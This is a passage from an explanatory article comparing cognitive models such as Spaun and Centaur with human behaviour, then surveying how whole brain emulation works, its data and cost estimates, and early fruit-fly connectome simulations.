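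A third digit is enough to cause a mistake. Let EIGHT be (2, 1, 0). P3 is (1, 0, 0), which leaves EIGHT unchanged, so the memory becomes (1, 4, 2). Retrieving the first item gives (4, 2, 1), which scores 8 for TWO, 0 for FIVE and 10 for EIGHT. EIGHT scores highest, so the model would write 8 instead of 2.

Real versions need more dimensions because random vectors with more elements overlap less. Choo and Eliasmith used 50 dimensions. With random vectors of length 1, the right item scores about 1, and each leftover typically adds or subtracts about 0.14. A list of two has only one leftover, but the six in a list of seven typically have a combined effect of about 0.35, enough to push a wrong item ahead now and then. The neurons also represent each vector imperfectly, which adds noise.

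Leftovers alone would make every position about equally hard to recall, but people do best at the start of a list (the primacy effect) and at the end (the recency effect). Choo and Eliasmith therefore added two processes. In the first, which stands for rehearsal, the memory of earlier items grows by 30% each time a new item arrives. In the second, a separate store fades, so it mostly contains the latest items. If that store loses half its strength at each step, the six items of a list end up with total strengths of 3.74, 2.92, 2.32, 1.94, 1.80 and 2.00. The first item is the strongest, and the fifth is weaker than the sixth. (The fading rate here is only an illustration.)

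### Spaun's scores beside people's

Each copy of Spaun has neurons with randomly drawn properties, so a set of copies can stand in for a group of volunteers. Eliasmith and colleagues tested how well 40 copies recalled lists of four, five, six and seven digits, which gives 22 positions to compare with human recall. The copies recalled the first and last digits best. In 17 of the 22 positions, the human average fell within the model's 95% confidence interval.

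If the model matched people exactly and the human averages had no error, about 21 of the 22 averages would fall inside the model's intervals. The human averages also came from a sample, but the study reported only averages, so the size of their error is unknown. With 4,000 copies of the model instead of 40, the intervals would be ten times narrower and would probably contain fewer of the human averages. The result supports a close resemblance between the model's curve and the human one in shape, and a fair resemblance in the numbers.

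Choo and Eliasmith found that their memory model also makes mistakes like people's. When people or the model recall an item in the wrong place, it is usually near the item's original position.

Spaun and people score almost the same on pattern-completion puzzles, but the comparison is less precise than the gap of one percentage point suggests. Five of the 36 puzzles in Raven's test require only the kind of inference that Spaun can make. People solve 89% of these, and guessing would solve 13%. Spaun's score of 88% is what Eliasmith and colleagues call a "match-adjusted" rate, which includes a correction defined in their supplement, so it is not simply the share of correct answers. The materials also differ, since people complete visual patterns and Spaun completes strings of digits.

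Spaun identifies 94% of new handwritten digits, compared with about 98% for people. This is a weaker comparison because the human figure comes from a study that used a different collection of digits.

Spaun's reaction times provide some of the best evidence, because Eliasmith and colleagues did not fit them. They took the speed of the model's responses from physiology, using four values for how long different neurotransmitters act. To add 4 and 3, Spaun counts 5, 6, 7 internally and then writes the answer. In an earlier version with 2.3 million neurons, each step took 419 ± 10 milliseconds, compared with 344 ± 135 milliseconds for people counting silently. The model is about a fifth slower than the average person but well within the human range, which is so wide that many other models would also fall within it. Stronger evidence is that the model's times become more variable as the count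 gets longer, as people's do.

Spaun has also generated predictions about people that, to Eliasmith's knowledge, psychologists had not yet tested when he described them. When the model answers questions about a list, it makes the most mistakes about items near the middle but takes the same time to answer whatever the item's position.

### How much the designers supplied

Spaun's abilities resemble people's largely because its designers built the resemblance in. They chose the eight tasks, decided what each brain area would do, and calculated most of the connection strengths with an optimisation method. To make the model copy handwriting, for example, Stewart and colleagues added five ways of drawing each digit, a connection that maps a digit's appearance onto the movements for drawing it, and one rule in the basal ganglia.

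The model's errors are mixed evidence that it thinks like a person. Choo and Eliasmith added rehearsal and fading because their basic scheme produced neither primacy nor recency, so the U-shaped curve is not a discovery. Its depth was less certain in advance. *Biological cognition*, a draft chapter for a book by Eliasmith, explains that the two adjustable values in a later version of the memory model came from separate experiments. One measured how often people rehearse each item on a list. In the other, after 15 seconds without rehearsal, people could still recall 65% of what they had first recalled. With those values fixed, the model reproduced several results that had not been used to set them, including the effect of rhyming letters on recall. This makes it much less likely that the designers tuned the curve to fit.

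It is less clear whether the neurons contribute to the human pattern. The draft chapter argues that they do, because the curve no longer matched people's when the group ran the equations directly, without neurons. The chapter attributes this difference to the maximum firing rate of real and simulated neurons. But the earlier paper by Choo and Eliasmith found that a version without neurons also fitted the human data well, with slightly more primacy than the neural version. The two studies used somewhat different equations and tests. At most, they show that neurons matter in some versions of the model.

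Spaun is least like a person in how it learns. Its connection strengths change in only one of the eight tasks, the choice between three rewards. In the pattern tasks, the model compares two lists in working memory, calculates the operation that turns one into the other and averages the result over the examples. It then applies that operation to a new list. This takes about two seconds, as it does in people, but does not change the connection strengths. Eliasmith and colleagues acknowledge that the model cannot learn a completely new task, has almost no concepts beyond the digits 0 to 9 and cannot move its eye. They also acknowledge that it does not explain how such a system would develop from birth.

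Eliasmith defends Spaun mainly by pointing to its range of tasks rather than its performance on any one. Many programs can recognise digits or repeat lists, but Spaun does both with the same parts, and its basal ganglia redirect information among them as the task requires. Eliasmith and colleagues describe the problem Spaun solves as coordination. Learning in the reward task also leaves its other seven abilities intact, which a model with only one ability could not demonstrate.

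*Building a Behaving Brain* argues that overfitting, which means adjusting a model so closely to one experiment that it fails on others, is implausible in Spaun because one set of values has to serve every task. This is a good argument about the numerical values, but it does not cover the rules in the basal ganglia, since the designers could write a new rule for each task without disturbing the rest. Spaun therefore shows how a brain might switch quickly between tasks it can already do, but not how people learn to do them.

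The philosopher Matteo Colombo, who was not involved in the project, accepts the emphasis on coordination. In *Why build a virtual brain?* (2016), he argues that the hardest problem for brain-inspired computing is achieving the flexibility of biological thought, and that adding more biological detail won't solve it. He considers Spaun one of the few large simulations to begin linking neurons with behaviour.

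### From eight tasks to instructions

The group has since dealt with some of these weaknesses. Choo's *Spaun 2.0* describes a rebuilt model with about 6.6 million neurons and 12 tasks. It is more accurate than the original at repeating lists and at both kinds of pattern completion. Its arm can adapt to unfamiliar forces, and its eye can handle colour images of 256 by 256 pixels. In the talk *How to build a brain*, Eliasmith (2023) said that the new model can sort images into 1,000 categories and that its recall of lists matches people's more closely.

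The most important addition is the ability to follow instructions. An experimenter can tell Spaun 2.0 to write one digit if it receives a picture of a police car and another digit otherwise. Instructions can also build on earlier results. In one demonstration, the model inferred the pattern "add two" from the pairs 1 to 3 and 2 to 4. It then reported the second digit in a new list, added two to every digit in that list, and finally added two to the position used in the earlier question, which was 2. Because instructions combine operations the model already has, they make the number of possible tasks much larger than the number of rules, but following them is not the same as learning a new skill.

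*General Instruction Following in a Large-Scale Biologically Plausible Brain Model* (Choo and Eliasmith, 2013) describes an earlier, smaller model that used 318,870 neurons to follow memorised commands, such as pressing one button for a 1 and another for a 2. The model took 77 milliseconds longer when it had to choose between two responses than when only one was possible.

In *The CUE Model*, Eliasmith presents a network that adds long-term memory, held in its connection strengths, to the short-term store. It reproduces primacy, recency and the usual order errors, as well as the Hebb repetition effect, in which people get better at recalling a list that keeps reappearing among others. This is closer to human memory than anything in the original Spaun, which keeps no lasting memory of a list. Another variant, BioSpaun, has more detailed neurons.

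Spaun is still not a general thinker. In the 2023 talk, Eliasmith called the model much simpler than a real brain and said there was "a very very long way to go". Computing time also limited the first version. *Eliasmith 2012 Supplemental II* gives 2.5 hours of processing for each simulated second, so showing the model seven digits would have taken more than five hours.

### Centaur: human choices without a brain

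*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) introduced Centaur, a network trained on an enormous record of human behaviour to predict what people do. This is the opposite of building a model from parts and then checking whether its behaviour looks human. The researchers started with Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion adjustable values, and fine-tuned it, which means they trained it further on a narrower set of data.

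The data set, Psych-101, contains more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 experiments, about 170 per person. Helmholtz Munich's *AI that thinks like us and could help explain how we think* lists risk-taking, learning from reward and moral dilemmas among the topics. The researchers rewrote every experiment by hand as text so that the model could predict a participant's next choice from what the participant had read.

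Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on people whose data they had left out of its training. It predicted their choices better than existing cognitive models, which psychologists usually build for one kind of experiment at a time. It also did well when the researchers gave the same problem a different story, changed the structure of a task or moved to a new subject area. These tests make it unlikely that the model had just memorised the average answer to each question. Fine-tuning brought its internal activity closer to measurements of human brain activity, but this is weaker evidence of a brain-like process, as Mesgarani's results with speech networks show.

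Researchers disagree about what this success means. Since the 1970s, some psychologists have hoped for a unified theory of cognition, a single set of mechanisms that would account for every kind of thought. Binz and colleagues presented Centaur as a step towards one. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) rejects this claim, arguing that Centaur provides no mechanisms of thought and is a step towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) similarly argues that matching people's choices does not show that a model reaches them as people do.

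*Not Even Wrong* argues that a network as flexible as Centaur can probably fit any data with some statistical regularity, including behaviour that no human has ever shown. Suppose people remembered the middle of a list best and forgot the ends. A Centaur trained on their answers would predict that pattern as readily as the real one, but Spaun's memory would keep producing the opposite pattern until its designers replaced the rehearsal and fading processes. A successful prediction by Spaun is therefore evidence for those processes, while one by Centaur mainly shows that the behaviour follows a pattern.

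Binz and colleagues make a more limited claim in the published paper, and *Not Even Wrong* notes that they had tempered it. They call a model that predicts behaviour in many settings a first step towards a theory, and suggest using Centaur to find better theories. In their example, people chose between two options after seeing ratings from experts of differing reliability. Another language model, DeepSeek-R1, had proposed a simple strategy that switched between two rules of thumb. The researchers looked for choices that Centaur predicted correctly and the simple strategy did not. In these cases, people often followed the more reliable expert even though the other option had more positive ratings overall. The researchers then replaced the switch with a weighted average of the two rules, which produced a small, readable model that predicted as well as Centaur.

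The example answers part of the criticism by showing that Centaur can help psychologists find an explanation even if it isn't one itself. But the explanation was the small model, which rather supports the critics' view of what Centaur lacks. The argument over mechanisms matters less for judging how human-like Centaur is, because the measure here is behaviour. Centaur shows that a program can make human-like choices without brain structure. It learned to do so from people, first through the text that trained the original language model and then through 10 million recorded decisions.

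### Abilities, errors, timing and limits

The two models resemble people in different ways. Centaur can do a far wider range of tasks, since it can take part in any experiment that someone can put into words. Spaun's tasks mostly involve lists of digits, but it takes an image as input and produces an arm movement, whereas Centaur takes a written description and produces a written choice.

Centaur and Spaun both reproduce human errors. Centaur predicts a poor decision because people in its training data made similar ones, whereas Spaun makes a mistake because vectors interfere with one another in its memory. Spaun's match with human errors does not prove that human memory works by convolution, since other mechanisms could produce the same errors (a problem called underdetermination). But Spaun at least has a definite mechanism that experimenters could disprove.

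Spaun models the timing of human thought better than a language model does. Its neurons take time to respond, so it takes longer to count further. A language model does the same amount of calculation for each piece of text it outputs, whether a person would make the decision quickly or slowly. Its running time therefore doesn't predict human reaction times, although a researcher could train it to predict them as numbers.

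It is harder to judge whether the models share human limits, because each also has limits that no person shares. Spaun, for example, is confined to ten concepts and a fixed gaze, unlike any healthy adult. Still, some of Spaun's limits come from parts that correspond to something in the brain, so researchers can damage those parts to see the effect. Eliasmith describes a related model that takes the same version of Raven's test as people do. Hundreds of copies of it produced the familiar bell curve of scores, and when the researchers removed neurons, as ageing does, the whole curve shifted towards lower scores. Centaur could learn to predict older people's lower scores from enough examples, but it has no neurons of the kind that ageing destroys.

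## How is a brain emulated from its neurons and connections?

Spaun's designers calculated most of its connections so that it would perform the tasks they had chosen. Researchers who want to emulate a brain must instead copy the connections of a real one, whatever those connections do. They record neurons in a living animal, map the wiring of its brain after death, and turn the map into equations that a computer can run. Nobody has yet done all of this with complete data for any animal.

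### From a living brain to a wiring diagram

Recording has to come first because mapping destroys the brain. Electrode arrays inserted into the tissue record the timing of spikes to the millisecond but usually pick up no more than about a thousand neurons. Calcium imaging has recorded about a million neurons at a time in mouse cortex. Researchers alter an animal's genes so that its neurons make a protein that glows when it binds calcium, which rushes into a neuron as it fires, and then film the glow through a microscope. But spikes in quick succession blur together because the glow changes slowly and the microscope often takes only 1 to 30 images a second. One version of the protein takes about 60 milliseconds to reach half its brightness and 150 to fade by half.

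According to Zanichelli and colleagues, no one has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once while telling individual cells apart. The best recordings cover about 80% of the brain in zebrafish larvae and about half the neurons in the worm *C. elegans*. The worm is hard to record, even though it has only 300 neurons, because it keeps moving. A crawling worm's head swings by nearly twice its own diameter every second (Schons, 2026, *Building Brains on a Computer*).

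Modellers use some of the recordings to set unknown values in the model and keep the rest to test it. They learn most from experiments that also interfere with the brain. In optogenetics, researchers make chosen neurons sensitive to light, switch them on or off, and watch how the others respond. This can show whether one neuron drives another or a third drives both.

After the recording, researchers preserve the brain with chemicals, stain it with heavy metals and cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick. An electron microscope photographs each slice, and software stacks the images and follows every neuron from one slice to the next. The software sometimes breaks one neuron into several pieces or joins pieces of different neurons, so people have to check the result. This took 33 person-years for the first version of the 2024 fly connectome, according to Mineault.

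Larger neurons take much longer to check. Schons puts the time at 20 to 30 minutes for a fly neuron and 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron. At that rate, the mouse's 70 million neurons would keep 1.4 million people busy for a year. Two new methods make the task less hopeless:

- PATHFINDER, a program from Google Research, reduces human checking by a factor of about 80. It contains a neural network that has learned what real neurons look like and rejects implausible joins.
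- Expansion microscopy swells the tissue with a polymer like the one in nappies, until an ordinary light microscope can resolve the synapses. Light microscopes can also detect coloured labels. The research organisation E11 Bio gives each neuron its own combination of marker proteins, so that software can match pieces of the same cell by colour.

### From synapse counts to spikes

The finished map gives the signed connectome matrix A, whose entry A_ij is the number of synapses from neuron j to neuron i, made negative if neuron j is inhibitory. If neuron 1 receives 31 synapses from excitatory neuron 2 and 5 from inhibitory neuron 3, the first row of the matrix is (0, 31, −5).

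The modeller also needs a rule for how each neuron responds to its inputs. Most connectome simulations use the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, a point neuron whose voltage drains back towards a resting value when no input arrives:

τ dV_i/dt = −(V_i − V_rest)

Each time neuron j fires, the voltage of neuron i jumps after a short delay:

V_i → V_i + w A_ij

When V_i reaches the threshold, neuron i fires and its voltage resets. The remaining symbols are:

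- V_i, the voltage across the membrane of neuron i, and V_rest, its resting value.
- τ, the time constant, which here sets how slowly the voltage drains away.
- w, the change in voltage that a single synapse causes. In the simplest models, w has the same value throughout the brain.

The leak works like the fading of activity in a region-dynamics model, but a sharp threshold replaces the smooth curve, so small errors matter more.

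In an idealised case, the threshold is 7 millivolts above rest, each excitatory synapse adds 0.275 millivolts, and all the inputs arrive at the same instant. Twenty-five excitatory inputs raise the voltage by 6.875 millivolts, which is too little to make the cell fire, but twenty-six raise it by 7.15 millivolts, which is enough. If neurons 2 and 3 fire together, neuron 1 receives the equivalent of 31 − 5 = 26 excitatory inputs, so it fires too. If the tracing software had missed one of the 31 excitatory synapses, the model's neuron 1 would not have fired.

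If w is 10% smaller, or 0.2475 millivolts, 28 inputs reach only 6.93 millivolts, so the cell needs 29 to fire. A cell with 26, 27 or 28 active inputs would therefore fire in the model with the original w but not in the model with the smaller one. Its spikes are inputs to other neurons, so the error can spread.

Wrong delays can also keep a model neuron from firing, even if every synapse count is right. If τ is 20 milliseconds, w stays at 0.275, and the inputs arrive in two equal batches 10 milliseconds apart, the effect of the first batch has fallen to 61% of its original size when the second arrives. Two batches of 13 reach only 5.74 millivolts, so the cell needs 32 inputs, in two batches of 16, to fire.

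Since the connectome doesn't supply w, modellers adjust it until the model's activity matches recordings. Suppose a real cell fires with 29 simultaneous inputs but not with 28. If the threshold is 7 millivolts above rest, w must lie between 0.241 and 0.25. If the threshold is 8 millivolts, w must lie between 0.276 and 0.286. Spikes alone cannot distinguish the two cases, but measuring the cell's voltage could. The problem grows quickly when every neuron has its own values. Zanichelli and colleagues report that observing a brain without intervening often provides too little information to determine these values, and recommend also stimulating or silencing chosen neurons.

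### What a connectome leaves unmeasured

A complete wiring diagram lacks more than the strengths and delays of the synapses. It also leaves out:

- The ion channels in each neuron's membrane, which are pores that let charged atoms through. Their types and positions determine the neuron's electrical properties.
- Most of the chemistry. Electron microscopes produce grey images that reveal little about which neurotransmitter a neuron releases or which receptors detect it.
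- Signals that travel without synapses, such as hormones and neuropeptides (small proteins that can act on many cells for a long time).
- The brain's activity at the moment of death, and the rules by which its connections would have changed with experience.

Expansion microscopy could provide some of the missing chemical information, since researchers can stain the swollen tissue for particular receptors and neurotransmitters. They would still have to work out how a given set of molecules determines a neuron's behaviour.

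### The requirements for a minimal emulation

Given these gaps, researchers need some standard for deciding what counts as an emulation at all. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the web version of their report, set five requirements for a "minimal brain emulation". The model must:

- include approximately all of the brain's neurons;
- take its connections from an accurate map of the synapses;
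- represent the diversity of cell types;
- use point neurons or something more detailed;
- run at the timescale of spikes.

The versions of the report differ on the first requirement. One defines a "whole brain" model as having at least 90% of the neurons, while the web version requires 95% of the neurons across 95% of the brain's volume. The fly model by Shiu and colleagues has more than 127,000 of the 139,255 neurons in the connectome, or about 91%, so it meets only the lower threshold. Its neurons also have identical electrical properties, so it is doubtful whether the model represents the diversity of cell types.

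The five requirements don't include learning, so a model whose connections never change could meet them. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons, who led the report, says a viable emulation must also include changes in the wiring, some types of non-neuronal cell, and modulatory systems such as hormones. No existing model has all of these.

### How much detail is enough?

The requirement for point neurons "or something more detailed" leaves open how much detail a good emulation needs. Sandberg and Bostrom look for scale separation, a level at which the larger behaviour no longer depends on smaller details. Their example is a laser, whose light comes from countless atoms interacting with an electromagnetic field. A physicist can predict how the beam grows and decays without following the atoms. In the brain, they suggest, a simple rule for a synapse's effect might replace its chemistry,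 or concentrations of molecules might replace the molecules themselves. They think it less likely that a model could ignore individual neurons and represent only minicolumns, small vertical groups of cells in the cortex. They conclude that whole brain emulation is infeasible if no such level exists above the atoms.

A modeller who chooses a coarser level saves computing power but needs to understand more about the brain. The physics of molecules is well known, but simulating every molecule in a brain would require an enormous computer. A model made of brain areas needs far less computing power, but the modeller has to know what each area computes.

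Einevoll, Destexhe and colleagues (2019), in *The Scientific Case for Brain Simulations*, explain why scale separation is harder to find in a brain than in a canister of gas. Swapping one gas molecule for another has no measurable effect on the gas as a whole, but a change in one DNA molecule can alter the whole brain, as in Huntington's disease. This shows that a detail's size is a poor guide to its importance. The comparison is a little unfair, though, because a person with Huntington's inherits the altered DNA in every cell, and a modeller could represent its effects without simulating DNA.

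Extra detail does not always help when modelling a single neuron. Einevoll and colleagues point out that point neurons reproduce recorded spikes very well when an experimenter injects current into a cell. This test favours point neurons because the current enters at one place, whereas a neuron in the brain receives thousands of inputs spread over a branching tree. A point neuron responds to 26 simultaneous inputs in the same way wherever they land. In a real neuron, inputs close together on one branch can set off a local spike, but the same number scattered over the tree may not.

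Compartment models represent a neuron's branches by dividing the neuron into small sections, each with its own voltage. The most detailed models have thousands of sections. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, note that modellers can merge sections to reduce computation, but errors grow gradually as the number of sections falls. There is no established rule for when to stop merging. Choosing the time step raises the same problem, because halving it usually makes the simulation more accurate but doubles the computation.

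Linssen and Koene would settle such choices by running a standard set of tests on the emulation, covering many skills, and devoting the available computing power to whichever details improved the results most. This is more practical than looking for a single correct level of detail, but it requires a working emulation. Because the tests focus on behaviour, a team could also improve its scores without getting closer to the brain's own mechanism.

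A synapse count leaves out gap junctions, which are direct electrical links between neurons. Unlike a synapse, a gap junction passes current whenever the two cells have different voltages, even if neither fires. Gap junctions add a term to the point-neuron equation, g_ij(V_j − V_i), where g_ij is the strength of the link. A synapse count also leaves out glia, the brain's non-neuronal support cells, which may also matter. In the part of the brain that acts as its clock, astrocytes, one type of glia, influence daily rhythms of movement. Zanichelli and colleagues say that nobody knows how much a faithful emulation depends on gap junctions or glia. They propose to find out in worms, flies and zebrafish larvae by collecting as much detail as possible and testing which parts improve the model.

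### Copying a brain without understanding it

Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap rests on the hypothesis that people can emulate a brain without understanding how the whole of it works. They need a database of its parts and the local rules for how those parts change from moment to moment. For example, if the brain combines the features of an object through rhythmic activity, an accurate model of the neurons will produce the rhythm even if its builders don't know what it is for. According to the roadmap, modellers still need theories to decide which data to collect, and some knowledge of the brain's larger-scale behaviour to check whether the emulation works.

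The economist Robin Hanson gives a reason to expect the hypothesis to hold. The brain evolved to process signals reliably, so the physical states that carry signals should be fairly well insulated from everything else that goes on in a cell. Artificial ears and eyes already work on this principle, reproducing the signals without the living tissue.

Randal Koene, the founder of the research foundation Carboncopies, took part in the workshop behind the roadmap, but he told the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in an interview that the document deals almost entirely with acquiring the brain's structure. He said it does not explicitly address what he considers a central problem, system identification, which means working out what an unknown component does from its inputs and outputs. His example is the work of Ted Berger, whose group built a prosthesis for the hippocampus by fitting equations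 to the spikes going in and out. To do the same for a whole brain, researchers would need extensive recordings of its activity as well as a connectome.

Koene accepts that nobody needs a total understanding of the brain, so this objection concerns the data, not the goal. In practice, researchers rarely know the right answer to check a reconstruction against. Carboncopies now runs a Brain Emulation Challenge in which researchers apply their methods to data from synthetic brains. Because the workings of these brains are fully known, researchers can see exactly where a reconstruction fails.

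Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies brain-like AI, disagrees with the roadmap more fundamentally. In *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* (2023), he argues that researchers will have to work out the brain's algorithms before they can emulate it. One of his examples is the neurons that release oxytocin during breastfeeding. While the young suckle, these cells fire in synchronised bursts every few minutes, and each burst sends a pulse of the hormone into the blood. No synapses or electrical junctions link the cells, so a connectome would show no connections between them. They coordinate by releasing chemicals from their dendrites, the branches that normally receive signals.

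Researchers took about twenty years to explain the bursts, which a computer model from 2008 reproduced, but describing what the cells do takes one sentence. Byrnes concludes that it is often easier to identify a circuit's function and program it than to derive the function from the properties of the cells. Similarly, the network that controls a lobster's stomach has only about thirty neurons, and researchers have known its wiring for decades, but they still cannot fully explain how its rhythms arise.

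The oxytocin model was built from the cells up, so such models can succeed. But its builders knew which behaviour they had to reproduce and could keep revising the model until that behaviour appeared. A team emulating an entire brain would not know what behaviour most circuits should produce. If the simulation failed, Byrnes argues, the team could not tell whether the cause was a missing chemical, a wrong delay or gene activity that nobody had measured. This is a strong argument against expecting a first attempt to work, but a weaker one against a programme that starts with small animals, whose neurons researchers can stimulate one at a time.

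Byrnes's alternative still uses a scan. Researchers would write readable programs for the brain's learning algorithms and load them with a particular person's connection strengths. Both sides therefore want a human connectome first, and Byrnes expects obtaining it to be the slow and expensive part.

### Size without function

A simulation can have as many neurons as a brain without working like one. The Blue Brain Project, which began in Switzerland in 2005, set out to simulate a rodent brain in great biological detail. In 2015, it published a model of a small piece of rat cortex with about 31,000 neurons, each with branches and ion channels. The team had no connectome of that tissue, so it used an algorithm to infer the connections from the shapes of the cells and other statistics. The Human Brain Project, a European programme with a budget of roughly €1 billion over ten years, pursued related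 goals. Both projects produced useful software and data, but several of Blue Brain's original aims were harder to reach than its founders expected.

In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai went to the opposite extreme and simulated 86 billion simple neurons, the usual estimate for the number in a human brain. They used a supercomputer with 14,000 GPUs, the processors that also run AI models. Schons calls the simulation the closest yet to a true model of the human brain. It ran at 1/120 of normal speed, so the five minutes or so of brain time it covered would have taken about ten hours. For much of that time, the processors were idle until messages arrived from other processors.

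The Fudan team had to guess most of the connections between neurons by extrapolating from an MRI scan of one of the researchers, which shows bundles of fibres but no individual cells. It also reduced the average number of synapses per neuron to 600, which Schons estimates is a fifth to a tenth of the real number. The resulting model has nearly 700,000 times as many neurons as the fly model by Shiu and colleagues, but the fly model uses measured connections, so it can make predictions about particular cells.

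Simulations on this scale are still useful because they show engineers which part of a computer will limit a future emulation. Guessed connections work almost as well as real ones for this purpose.

### Does behaviour emerge from detail?

Chris Eliasmith, who led the Spaun project, and Oliver Trujillo have criticised large simulations on these grounds. They argue that a brain model will deliver its promised benefits only if its builders tie it closely to behaviour and can vary the amount of detail. They worry about projects that insist on one "correct" level of detail and expect interesting behaviour simply to emerge. On this view, modellers cannot tell which details to include unless they have a behaviour to explain.

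Einevoll and colleagues, all of whom worked on the Human Brain Project, reply in effect that critics confuse a model with the software that runs it. They compare a brain simulator to calculus. Newton needed calculus to derive the planets' orbits from his law of gravity, but calculus was not part of the law, and he could have used it to test a different one. A simulator likewise calculates what any proposed network would do. They deny that collecting data and putting them into a large simulator is enough to understand the brain, and describe the first big models as "plausible skeleton models" for others to improve.

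Einevoll and colleagues also agree with Eliasmith and Trujillo that models should vary in detail. They want simulators for three kinds of model, made of branching neurons, point neurons and whole populations, with the simpler kinds derived from the more detailed ones where possible. The remaining disagreement is about what to test. Einevoll and colleagues would compare a model mainly with physical measurements, such as spikes and the electric fields around neurons, and keep whichever models predict them best. They expect whole classes of model to do equally well at first, and new experiments to rule some out. This could produce an accurate model of a circuit without explaining what the circuit is for. That matters less for an emulation, which only has to copy the circuit, than for a theory.

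In *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience*, Boyden and Körding (2025) argue for starting from the brain's parts. They say the brain has so many regions, cell types and molecules that almost any hypothesis about it will be wrong, and that testing hypotheses one by one rarely reveals how the system works. In physics, by contrast, once physicists knew how the basic components behaved, engineers could simulate a microchip or a bridge before building it.

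One proposal is to start with the worm C. elegans, which has 302 neurons and therefore 90,902 possible effects of one neuron on another. Researchers would stimulate each neuron while recording the rest, then map the wiring and molecules of the same animal. They would build a simulation from the measured effects. To test it, they could disable an ion channel or stimulate a neuron in the model, do the same in a living worm, and compare the results.

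This plan avoids part of the criticism because it involves measuring how neurons affect one another, instead of assuming that the effects will emerge from anatomy. But stimulating neurons one at a time would not be enough. In the idealised point-neuron case, if two neurons each make 13 synapses onto a third, stimulating either one alone raises the third neuron's voltage by 3.575 millivolts, which is too little to make it fire. Stimulating both makes it fire. Boyden and Körding allow for stimulating groups of neurons, but the number of possible groups grows far faster than the number of pairs. They also acknowledge another weakness in the comparison with microchips, which is that transistors come in a few types, whereas each neuron has many properties that researchers would have to measure.

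### Data, computers and money

The size of a dataset depends on the image resolution. If each point in an image represents a cube 10 nanometres wide and takes up one byte, a cubic millimetre of brain fills a petabyte (1,000 terabytes). A mouse brain has a volume of somewhat under 500 cubic millimetres, so it would fill about half an exabyte (an exabyte is a million terabytes). One version of the 2025 report gives that figure and another gives twice as much, which would fit two bytes per point. AI-based compression can reduce the storage by a factor of up to 128.

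The estimates below come from the two versions of the report and from Schons. The computing figures assume simple neuron models and a simulation that runs as fast as a real brain.

| | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 70 million | 86 billion |
| Images of the whole brain | 0.5 to 1 exabyte | 1,000 to 2,800 exabytes |
| Computer memory | 1 to 2 terabytes | 1,000 to 3,000 terabytes |
| Calculations per second | 0.1 to 10 quadrillion | about 10,000 quadrillion |
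| GPUs | about 20 | about 20,000 |
| Cost of the first connectome | $100 million to a few hundred million | about $100 billion |
| Cost of the first emulation | about $1 billion | tens of billions of dollars |

Estimates of the calculations needed to emulate a mouse brain span a wide range because versions of the report differ by a factor of 50 to 100. This uncertainty matters less than it seems to, because memory and communication between processors are tighter limits than calculation. A large data centre could already hold an emulation of a human brain that uses simple model neurons. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) identifies a shortage of good experimental data as the main barrier, rather than hardware or algorithms.

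The cost of mapping has fallen quickly. In 2023, the Wellcome Trust estimated that mapping a mouse connectome would take up to 17 years and cost $200 million to $300 million for imaging and $7 billion to $21 billion for human proofreading. If PATHFINDER cut the cost of all the proofreading by a factor of 80, the proofreading would cost about $90 million to $260 million. Schons now thinks a team could map the mouse brain in about five years for $100 million, but this relies on combining methods that no one has yet used together on a whole mouse brain.

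The figures for humans are much less certain. Imaging a human brain within ten years would require about 30,000 of today's electron microscopes working in parallel. Schons's estimate for the first human emulation is also lower than the $100 billion estimated for the first human connectome, even though the emulation would need the connectome. The connectome estimate is based on current prices for microscopes and storage, so the two estimates are consistent only if those prices fall substantially.

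Schons expects an accurate emulation of an animal with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fly or a zebrafish larva, within three to eight years, for around $100 million. A mouse might follow in the 2030s and a human by the late 2040s, but Schons allows for costs ten times higher, and for delays of ten years for the mouse and 20 to 50 for the human. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* also puts a human emulation a few decades away. Schons doubts that AI will shorten the wait dramatically, because much of the work is handling tissue, and chemistry and physics limit how fast that can be done.

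All of these forecasts depend on inferring each neuron's behaviour from its shape, connections and molecules, using rules learned in smaller animals. No method for doing this exists yet. Zanichelli and colleagues think it will never be possible to record every neuron in a living human brain, so modellers could not fit a human emulation to complete recordings, as they hope to do for a worm. Schons calls inferring behaviour this way speculative and surprisingly underexplored, and suggests testing it in a series of progressively larger studies that would probably cost tens of millions of dollars.

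## How much of a real brain's computation do connectome models reproduce?

The fruit fly provides the best evidence so far on how much of a brain's activity researchers can infer from its wiring. Its connectome is nearly complete, and geneticists can switch a single type of neuron on or off in a living fly, so they can check a model one cell type at a time. The main fly models take their connections from a connectome but set the electrical properties it lacks in different ways. One gives every neuron the same values, others learn the values through training, and another draws them at random. A correct prediction is stronger evidence of the wiring's role when the team could adjust less of the model and knew less about the answer beforehand.

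### Feeding and grooming with identical neurons

In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) built the whole-brain fly model in which all neurons have the same electrical properties. They took these properties from earlier work on flies and adjusted only the effect of each synapse, which they set at 0.275 millivolts. They used each neuron's predicted neurotransmitter to determine whether it excites or inhibits others.

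No neuron in this model fires until someone activates one. The team activated the sugar-sensing neurons and observed MN9, a motor neuron whose muscle helps extend the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. With the measured connection strengths, MN9 fired in every simulation. When the team shuffled the strengths at random, it fired in only one of 100 simulations. The response therefore depends on which connections are strong, not only on how many are.

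Earlier experiments had found ten types of neuron that respond to sugar and can make a fly extend its proboscis. In the model, all ten responded to sugar and eight could make MN9 fire. The model was less accurate about which types are necessary. Five are necessary in living flies, but silencing each of these in the model reduced MN9's firing by more than 20% for only three.

Biologists already knew these answers, so the new predictions are better evidence. One concerned the Ir94e taste neurons, which respond to low concentrations of salt, among other things. Researchers had thought that activating these neurons attracted flies, but the model predicted that it would suppress feeding, though less strongly than activating the neurons that taste bitter substances. Experiments confirmed both parts. Activating either class stopped flies from extending the proboscis to a weak sugar solution, but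 only activating the bitter-sensing neurons did so when the solution was strong.

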